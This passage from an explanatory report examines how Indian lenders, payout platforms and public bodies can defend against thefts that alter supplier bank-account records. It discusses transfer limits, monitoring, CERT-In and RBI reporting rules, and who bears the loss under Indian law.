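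Brazil has tried a version that relies on verification as well as a time delay. The Paypers' *Brazil's Central Bank tightens Pix security on new devices* reports that users of Pix, the country's instant payment system, can send only 200 reais (about $40) at a time and 1,000 reais a day from an unfamiliar device until their bank has validated it. Banks may also hold flagged incoming transfers for up to 72 hours. A payout platform could similarly set a low limit on payments to a changed account number until someone has confirmed the number with the supplier.

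### Payment limits

India TV reported that CERT-In and I4C advised financial firms in early November to set limits per transaction and per day. Limits can reduce losses even when a fraud goes undetected. But a diverted supplier payment differs from an ordinary one only in where the money goes, so a limit low enough to stop it would also stop legitimate payments of the same size. Limits are more useful against invented payments, whose size the thief chooses, and against long series of transfers.

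Brazil provides the clearest figure on how much a limit restricts honest users. On 5 September 2025, after criminals had targeted at least $315 million, its central bank capped transfers at 15,000 reais (about $2,770) for certain firms that connected to the financial network through outside technology providers, according to Central Banking's *Brazil steps up financial system security after hacks*. Bloomberg's *Fintechs Face New Rules in Brazil as Cyberattacks Show Gaps* (2025) notes that larger fintech companies with authorised subsidiaries were not subject to the cap.

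The central bank's governor, Gabriel Galípolo, said that 99 per cent of corporate transfers were below that amount, Ayres reported for Reuters. He argued that the cap would force attackers, who typically relied on large single transfers, to make many smaller ones. Because the figure counts transfers, the remaining 1 per cent may still include a large share of the money. The figure also doesn't measure how much theft the cap prevented.

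In one of the Brazilian attacks, thieves drained about 400 million reais from a single provider's reserve account. At 15,000 reais each, that would take nearly 26,700 transfers. The thieves who robbed Whizdm Finance made about 12 transfers a minute, and at that rate the Brazilian theft would take roughly 37 hours. A bank would have a good chance to stop it in that time, unless nobody was watching over a weekend.

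The Whizdm thefts also show the weakness of a limit on single transfers, since the gang stole the money in many small ones. A limit on the daily total would have stopped them sooner. But that limit has to be high enough for the organisation's busiest day of legitimate payments, so it may allow a very large theft on a quiet day. Separate daily limits for weekdays and weekends would fit the pattern of attacks better.

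Whoever controls the software should not be able to raise the limit. If the limit is stored with the approval relationships, an attacker can edit both, so a client should ask its bank to enforce a limit too.

In Brazil the limit also gave providers a reason to improve. The law firm Demarest says the cap no longer applies to a payment institution on Pix once it uses a provider that the central bank has accredited and supplies an assurance report. An Indian bank could write a similar term into its contract with a payout platform and raise the limit after an independent audit.

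### Separating clients and linking changes to payments

Keeping clients' systems separate, as CERT-In advises, is a way to limit the number of victims. A payout platform may keep hundreds of clients' beneficiary records in one database, so an intruder who can edit one client's records may be able to edit them all.

The same Brazilian episode shows how large the shared risk can be. Chambers' *Banking and Finance 2025* (2025) describes the 400-million-real loss as part of a wider incident, initially estimated at 800 million reais across eight institutions. The incident led to sector-wide reviews of the interfaces that technology providers use to connect banks and payment firms to the network. The estimate doesn't show how much separation would have saved.

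Separating clients does not protect the first client whose records an attacker changes. It also fails if the provider's support staff use one login for all the separate databases, because an attacker who steals that login can reach every client. A provider therefore has to separate administrative accounts and stored keys as well as data, and give each support worker access only to the client they are helping at the time. This requires spending on extra systems and slows down support, which is probably why smaller platforms have avoided it.

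Joint monitoring, the other recommendation for providers, is the only control in the table that covers the whole sequence. In the pump example, the edit, the approval and the payment each looked normal, and each might appear in a different log. Software that connects the three can check whether a large payment is going to an account number that changed that week.

In related advice in early November, CERT-In and I4C told financial firms to watch for sudden changes in beneficiary profiles, payment descriptions and volumes. They also wanted the security, transaction-monitoring and IT teams to work closely together. That coordination may be harder than writing the software, because the security team usually knows about strange logins and the finance team knows about strange payments.

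Monitoring can also catch an account number changed after approval, which most other controls miss. The software only has to compare the approved account number with the one in the instruction sent to the bank. It can also flag a new approver whose first use of a power is on a large refund.

An attacker can defeat this control by deleting or changing the logs, so the provider should immediately send copies to a system that its ordinary administrators cannot edit. A client that can see the logs for its own records can also check them for suspicious changes. A rule that covers only the past seven days will miss an account number changed a month earlier, so thieves who wait are harder to catch. Covering a longer period catches more of them but raises more false alarms.

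### The cost of false alarms

Few changes to bank details are fraudulent, so even an accurate check will stop more honest people than fraudsters. Suppose, with invented figures, that clients of a payout platform change bank details 10,000 times in a month and 5 of the changes are fraudulent. An automatic check catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent changes and holds 2 per cent of the honest ones.

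On average, the control will catch 4.5 frauds a month. It will also hold about 200 of the 9,995 honest changes, or 2 per cent. Staff will then have around 204 held changes to examine, of which roughly one in 45 is fraudulent.

Confirming them all at ten minutes a call takes about 34 hours a month, compared with 1,670 hours to call about every change. The 34 hours come to seven or eight for each fraud caught. If the average fraud were worth even ₹1 lakh, few finance directors would object to the expense.

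The greater danger is that staff stop believing the alarms. After calling 44 suppliers in a row whose changes were genuine, an employee may release the 45th change without calling. If tired staff released one in five of the frauds the platform flagged, it would stop 3.6 frauds a month instead of 4.5, or 72 per cent instead of 90 per cent. Suppliers add to the pressure, since about 200 honest ones will be waiting for their money.

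Reducing false alarms may therefore be worth more than catching a few extra frauds. If the platform cut wrongful holds from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it would hold only about 50 honest changes, and one alarm in 12 would be real. If it raised the detection rate from 90 to 95 per cent, it would catch one more fraud every four months. It could reduce false alarms by combining signals, for example holding a change only when the name does not match and a large payment is due.

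Under these figures, the automatic check would still miss about one fraud every two months, so clients would need to reconcile their largest payments with their own records.

### What faster intrusions change

Most of the controls above take as long as they did before. Phoning a supplier, for example, takes the same time whether a person or an AOF broke in. Defences that depend on catching an intruder before the payment have lost the most time. CERT-In found that attackers using AI could finish within a few hours of getting in.

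CERT-In's May 2026 Blueprint deals with those defences. Its 38 pages cover AI-assisted break-ins, and none of its controls concerns beneficiary records or payment approvals. It does set short target times for repairing software flaws:

| Finding | Target time to repair or contain it |
|---|---|
| Flaw that attackers already exploit, on internet-facing and most valuable systems | 12 hours where feasible |
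| Critical flaw that outsiders can reach | 1 day |
| Flaw that attackers already exploit, on internal systems | 1 day, unless the organisation documents another safeguard |
| Critical flaw on a high-value internal system | 3 days |
| Other high-severity flaw | 5 days |

If no repair exists yet, CERT-In tells organisations to isolate the system, restrict access to it, or switch off the affected feature. It also wants them to scan again after a repair to confirm it worked, which is relevant to the lenders that were attacked again after incomplete repairs.

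Even the shortest repair target is longer than "a few hours", CERT-In's attack time. The attack time runs from first access, while the repair target runs from when the organisation learns of a flaw. Quick repairs will leave attackers fewer ways in, but an organisation can meet every target and still suffer a complete theft between learning of a flaw and repairing it. Repairing software flaws also doesn't stop a thief who logs in with a stolen password.

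That is a good reason to follow the Blueprint's first principle, "assume breach", which means preparing for an attacker who is already inside. For payments, this means assuming that someone can already edit the provider's records. Checking an outside record or telephoning the supplier still works under that assumption, but adding a third approval on the provider's screen usually doesn't.

CERT-In also recommends automation, with human approval for critical actions. Software can stop a suspicious payment within a second and hold it until someone has called the supplier. If a person reviews the payment only after the software releases it, an IMPS transfer may already have passed through several mule accounts. An automatic hold also works on a Sunday night, when an attacker may be counting on empty offices. Whoever releases the payment needs information from outside the system, or their approval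 has the same weakness as the other approvals.

Under the Blueprint, organisations should add a second check to critical logins, repair the most dangerous flaws and turn on security logging within seven days. They should strengthen oversight of suppliers by day 30 and run simulated attacks by day 60. An organisation that began on the publication date, 25 May, would have finished in late July, well before the October thefts. A small lender or public body would struggle to meet this timetable. To protect against altered records, it would do well to start keeping an outside list of account numbers in the first week.

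CERT-In and I4C told financial firms to run authorised exercises that imitate attacks at machine speed, and to measure how quickly their security teams and payment controls respond. A payout platform could adapt this by changing a test supplier's account number to that of another account the platform owns. It would make the change when few staff are on duty and record whether anyone stops the next payment. After a few dozen tests, it would have its own estimate of how many altered records its approvers miss, which could replace the invented figures above.

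## Who must report, who supervises and who bears the loss

An organisation that discovers an altered record after the money has gone must report the theft within hours and then work out who will pay for it. Indian law is fairly clear about reporting, but much less clear about who bears the loss.

### Advice and binding rules

An organisation that ignores CERT-In's recommendations of 20 November commits no offence. But under Section 70B of the Information Technology Act, anyone who disobeys the agency's April 2022 directions or withholds information it demands risks up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 crore, or both.

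The maximum fine was ₹1 lakh until 30 November 2023, according to MeitY's *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023), a memo from the electronics and IT ministry. Parliament kept the prison term even though it removed prison for several other breaches of the Information Technology Act. TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* (2026) does not list the Information Technology Act among the laws that a similar amending Act changed this year.

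The 2022 directions apply to government bodies, but the penalty clause names only service providers, intermediaries, data centres, a "body corporate" and persons. A government department that reports late may therefore face no penalty, unless a court reads "person" broadly. This matters for the November cases because some of them involved government-linked payments.

Advisories can still have legal consequences. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), a law-firm note, argues that regulators increasingly treat CERT-In's high-severity advisories as a standard for compliance. It also says that CERT-In has asked organisations to show that they follow relevant advisories. A payout platform that ignored the November advisory would probably find it harder to argue in a later dispute that it had taken reasonable care.

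### When the six hours start

CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) requires companies, service providers and government organisations to report an incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. The 20 types of reportable incident include unauthorised access to IT systems and attacks affecting digital payment systems. CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* defines a cyber security incident to include unauthorised changes to data, which covers an altered beneficiary record.

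The time limit for reporting starts when someone notices the incident, not when the attacker changes the record. In the water board example, nobody had to report anything on Monday, when the attacker edited the record, or on Thursday, when the board made the payment, because nobody had noticed. When the pump maker calls about its overdue invoice, the board learns that money is missing but not yet that someone tampered with a record. The clearest starting point is when staff see that the account number on the payment is not the pump maker's, though a cautious board would count from the call.

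Organisations must report a theft within hours of noticing it, but they have no deadline for noticing it, so one that rarely checks its records may go months without having to report. The directions also require organisations to keep system logs for only 180 days, so a provider may lawfully have deleted the relevant logs before anyone notices a theft.

Once the board and its provider both know of an incident, both must report it. CERT-In says in the FAQs that whoever notices an incident must report it, and that a contract cannot transfer this duty. A confidentiality clause does not remove the duty either.

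The FAQs apply the six-hour deadline only to listed incidents that also meet certain criteria, such as severe attacks on public infrastructure, data breaches, and large-scale or frequent intrusions. A single changed account number might meet none of these criteria. But the FAQs are not a legal document, and the directions set no such threshold, so it is safer to report within six hours anyway.

CERT-In also says it will use its penalty powers reasonably, when non-compliance is deliberate. Early evidence suggests that few organisations met the deadline. *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, a November 2026 opinion piece in The Quint, reports that replies to right-to-information requests in early 2023 showed only 15 entities had reported on time. CERT-In said then that it had no data on overall compliance. The government exempted the agency from the right-to-information law in November 2023,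 so outsiders cannot easily find out whether reporting has improved.

### The argument over six hours

In May 2022, eleven business groups, most of them American or European, wrote to the government that the directions could harm cybersecurity in India (Rekhi, 2022, *CERT-In's Requirements May Make it Difficult to do Business in India*). One of them, the software industry group BSA, also wrote separately to ask that organisations have 72 hours to report an incident after confirming it (BSA, 2022). It argued that victims understand little in the first one to three days, and that early reports would take staff away from containing the attack and flood CERT-In with incomplete or wrong information.

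The government refused to relax the deadline. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said that some countries required immediate reporting, according to Deccan Herald's *Government to press ahead with strict cybersecurity rules despite industry concerns*. Free Press Journal's *Government ultimatum to VPN providers* reports that he called six hours "very generous" and said Indonesia and Singapore were stricter. CERT-In gave an answer more useful to a victim, which is that an organisation may report what it knows within six hours and add the rest later.

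BSA's argument is strongest for data breaches, where it can take days to find out what an intruder copied. In a payment theft, the victim knows the amount, the time and the receiving account almost as soon as it discovers the loss. Those details are enough for a first report, and CERT-In could use them to warn other organisations about the mule account.

BSA also wanted only the affected business to report, arguing that its service providers cannot judge how serious an incident is. But when records have been altered, the provider can often judge this better than the business. The water board has little more than a bank statement, while its provider has the log showing who changed the account number and can check whether the same login changed other clients' records.

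### Reporting the ₹48 lakh theft

Suppose the water board's clerk confirms at 11 a.m. that the payment meant for the pump maker went to the wrong account. The board then has several organisations to contact.

| Whom to contact | Who contacts them | Deadline | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paying bank | The board | None in CERT-In's directions, but sooner is better | Contact the receiving bank and block further payments |
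| The 1930 helpline or the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal | The board | "Promptly" | Start the process for freezing the money |
| CERT-In | The board and its provider | 5 p.m. for the board; six hours after learning of the theft for the provider | Analyse the attack, assist the victims and warn others |
| The RBI, through its DAKSH portal | Banks and NBFCs, so not the board | Six hours from detection | Supervise the bank or lender |

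Reports of an unauthorised payment should go first to the bank and the helpline, because they can help to stop the money. Mint reported that CERT-In repeated the six-hour rule for reports to itself in its November advisory, but for unauthorised payments it asked only for prompt reports to the portal or helpline. A board that treated six hours as the target for every report could comply fully and still lose its best chance of having the money frozen.

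When a victim complains through the portal or helpline, an I4C system alerts the bank that received the money. That bank can put a hold on whatever remains. If the thief has moved the money on, the next bank needs an alert too. Hindustan Times reported that NBFCs and fintech firms can report fraudulent transactions to I4C in bulk, which would help a lender with hundreds of transfers to trace.

If the victim were an NBFC, it would also report through DAKSH, the RBI's online supervision portal. The water board's bank would have to decide whether the theft counted as an incident at the bank, since the bank's systems had worked as intended.

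### How much of the money comes back

The reported warnings from CERT-In and I4C give no figure for how much of the lenders' stolen money banks froze or returned. The nearest Indian figure comes from UCO Bank, which disclosed in November 2023 that a technical fault had credited ₹820 crore to customers' accounts through IMPS. A day later it said it had recovered ₹649 crore, or 79 per cent, partly by blocking those accounts, according to Mint's *RBI alerts banks on heightened cyber security threats, gives action plan* (2024).

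That is close to a best case, because the bank knew which accounts had received the money, and most of the recipients were presumably ordinary customers who, unlike thieves, had no plan to move it on.

A delay of a few hours can decide how much stolen money a freeze catches. If thieves moved half of the remaining money out of the mule account every hour, a freeze after one hour would catch ₹24 lakh of the water board's ₹48 lakh, while a freeze after six hours would catch only ₹75,000. The rate is invented, and banks may find some of the money in the next account.

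Most victims of record alteration start much later than that, because they learn of the theft from an unpaid supplier or an audit. Even Niyogin Fintech, which reconciled its books, found the false payments 13 days after the last one. Quick reporting can therefore help only organisations that also check their payments quickly.

### Who supervises payout platforms and technology providers

The RBI directly supervises payment aggregators. These firms help customers pay merchants and then pass the money on to the merchants (Patodia, 2025, *An Analysis Of The Reserve Bank Of India's Master Direction*). Online shops often use one for checkout. Aggregators that are not banks need the RBI's authorisation and a net worth of at least ₹15 crore when they apply, rising to ₹25 crore within three years. They must keep the money they collect in escrow, separate from their own funds (Outlook Business, 2025,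 *RBI Issues New Master Directions for Payment Aggregators, Rules Take Effect Immediately*).

A payout platform moves money in the opposite direction, from a business to its suppliers. A firm that only does this does not clearly fit the definition. Some firms also collect payments, and the RBI supervises them for that reason. A client should ask which services the firm's authorisation covers.

On 5 November 2026, the RBI issued a single cybersecurity rulebook for non-bank payment system operators, including payment aggregators and card networks. It requires annual system audits and gives operators six hours to report attacks to the RBI (Kawale, 2026, *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment system operators*). Operators must also keep audit logs for at least five years, about ten times as long as the 180 days CERT-In requires (NDTV Profit, 2026, *RBI Consolidates Cybersecurity Rules,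 Prescribes New Safeguards For Non-Bank Payment Firms*). Small operators have until April 2028 to comply.

One of the new safeguards requires operators to impose a wait of at least 12 hours on online transactions after a customer changes a registered mobile number or email address. As reported, the rule covers the customer's own contact details and would not apply to altered records of a supplier's bank account.

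The rules apply to other technology companies only through contracts. Operators must make sure that unregulated firms they work with, such as payment gateways and vendors, follow the RBI's directions "subject to mutual agreement". A small operator may struggle to get a large software company to agree. The RBI can also demand more from a bank or lender that uses a vendor than from the vendor itself.

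The water board's provider is further from the RBI's reach because its client is a public body. The RBI might influence it through the bank that accepts its payment instructions, but the bank sees those instructions, not the screen where support staff edit suppliers' details. According to Mint's *Will AI make banking riskier?* (2026), the RBI recognised in its September 2026 bulletin that a weakness at a connected fintech or software provider can affect others. This does not give the RBI authority over every software company that handles invoices.

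CERT-In's 2022 directions bind such a provider, since they apply to almost any business. They require it to report incidents, keep logs, synchronise its clocks and name a contact person. CERT-In says in the FAQs that it seeks information case by case after incidents, not as a standing arrangement. Its role is therefore quite different from that of a supervisor that inspects a firm every year.

The agency has since asked more of technology companies. Mondaq's *CERT-In's New AI-Vulnerability Guidelines* (2026) describes guidelines of 10 June under which software vendors, cloud companies and other providers should report serious software flaws immediately to CERT-In and every affected Indian customer. The note says CERT-In may enforce these duties itself. Even if it can, the duties would not cover a support worker's permission to change an account number, because that is not a software flaw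 of this kind.

CERT-In's guidelines of 4 November on auditing AI systems have a similar limit. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* says they cover systems used by government agencies and private companies, but a payment workflow without AI falls outside them. The Quint's writer adds that they cite no legal provision authorising them and no penalty, and that they bind the auditors on CERT-In's approved list more than the companies that build AI.

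If a provider serves neither banks nor payment operators, none of these rules requires anyone to inspect, before a theft, whether it confirms changes of bank details or keeps its clients' records separate. A government client can require both practices in its contract and send an auditor to check them, so the protection depends on how well each public body buys its software.

### What the RBI and the banks did

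The RBI had begun to press banks about AI before the autumn thefts. *RBI asks banks to assess AI risk gaps* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) reported that the RBI had asked them to complete a board-approved assessment of the risks from the newest AI models by the end of June.

In October it told banks and payment firms to treat their entire system as compromised after any breach or leaked credential, until forensic experts had cleared it. NDTV Profit's *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Put Banks On Alert* says the instructions also covered outside vendors, and that attackers had targeted about 20 financial institutions. This is a sensible response to the repeat attacks on lenders that had repaired only part of the damage. It is also expensive, and a small lender may struggle to find forensic experts when many others need them.

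By 30 October the RBI was also asking banks for proof that they followed its existing rules and for details of how they were preparing for AI-related attacks. A consultant to large banks told Reuters, in the report carried by Business Standard, that banks had been slow to apply those rules. That week CERT-In trained 300 officials from more than 55 financial institutions.

Banks then passed some of the pressure on to the fintech firms that send payments through them. Business Standard's *Banks push fintechs to plug fraud risks amid surge in digital payments* (2026) describes an email in which a bank cited RBI advisories and fraud-related developments at a large payment aggregator. Banks asked their partners to check new merchants more carefully, tighten beneficiary registration, and restrict payouts made without human review. Payment firms also began replacing their API keys more often and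 accepting instructions only from approved internet addresses.

New keys and approved addresses help against forged requests but not altered records. Tighter beneficiary registration would help against altered records if it also covered changes to existing beneficiaries.

All these measures predate 20 November and were aimed at the financial sector. A bank could apply the same conditions to a payout platform that serves public bodies, and has a commercial reason to, because it may end up in a dispute over the money.

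### Who bears the loss

In the pump example, everyone except the thief can say they followed the agreed procedure. No reported Indian judgment appears to settle who bears the loss when a payment was technically authorised but relied on an altered record. The answer probably comes from ordinary contract law and a few banking rules.

The pump maker has the strongest position. A buyer normally discharges a debt by paying the supplier or someone the supplier has authorised to receive the money. The holder of the mule account was neither, so the board still owes ₹48 lakh. If the pump maker is a registered micro or small enterprise, a 2006 law also entitles it to compound interest at three times the RBI's bank rate once the payment is overdue. The pump maker may still wait months for its money, and a small company might not survive the delay.

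The board would have a better defence if the attackers had broken into the pump maker's email and used it to request the change. It could then argue that the supplier's poor security had allowed the attackers to mislead it. A contract might also say that paying the account on record settles the bill, although a supplier would be unwise to agree to that.

The board therefore bears the loss first. It has paid ₹48 lakh to a thief and still owes its supplier the same amount. If the thief is found, the board can sue them. It can also try to recover the loss from a bank or the provider.

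The board's own bank has a good defence. A bank may normally debit an account when it receives an instruction in the form its customer agreed to, and this instruction came from the board's provider with the right credential. Since 2017, RBI rules have limited customers' liability for unauthorised electronic transactions. A customer bears no loss if the fault lies with neither the customer nor the bank and the customer reports the transaction within three working days.

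This probably does not protect the board. The bank can argue that the payment was authorised because the board's own finance director approved it, and that a provider the board hired counts as part of the customer rather than as an outsider. Even if the board won both points, it would probably have missed the three-day deadline. The RBI released revised rules for consultation on 6 March 2026, according to Construction World's *RBI Strengthens Framework on Unauthorised Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026), but the new compensation they introduce is for small-value fraud.

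A claim against the bank that held the mule account is harder still, because the board has no contract with it and would have to show that the bank was careless in opening or monitoring the account.

That leaves the provider, whose support login the attacker used. Under Section 73 of the Indian Contract Act, 1872, someone who breaks a contract owes compensation for loss that naturally follows from the breach, or that both sides knew was likely when they made the contract. A diverted payment is a natural result of letting an intruder edit bank details. But the board first has to show a breach. This is fairly easy if the contract required two people to approve each change and the provider allowed one. If the provider only promised "reasonable security", the two sides could argue for years over what was reasonable in November 2026.

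The contract may also cap the provider's liability, often at a year's fees. If the water board pays the provider ₹12 lakh a year, it might win its case and still recover only a quarter of its loss. The provider can argue that it owes less because the board never phoned the pump maker to confirm the new account number.

Under the Information Technology Act, government adjudicating officers can also hear claims for damage of up to ₹5 crore, which would cover the pump payment. Larger claims go to court. Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, found that officers had awarded between ₹50,000 and ₹1.3 crore for negligent security, but such orders are infrequent. Those orders also concerned rules on sensitive personal data, and a pump company's account number may not count as personal.

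The result could depend on how the attacker got in and what they did. If the attacker used a board employee's login or tricked an employee into making the change, the provider could reasonably blame the board. If the attacker changed an approval relationship to release a fake refund, there would be no unpaid supplier. The board could then argue that nobody with real authority had approved the payment, and the bank would reply that it could not have known this.

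In each version, the provider's log is the best evidence of what happened. The board may therefore need records held by the company it is suing, and CERT-In's directions require that company to keep them for only 180 days. A client can avoid this with a contract that requires the provider to keep logs for several years and send the client a copy of every change to a supplier's bank details.
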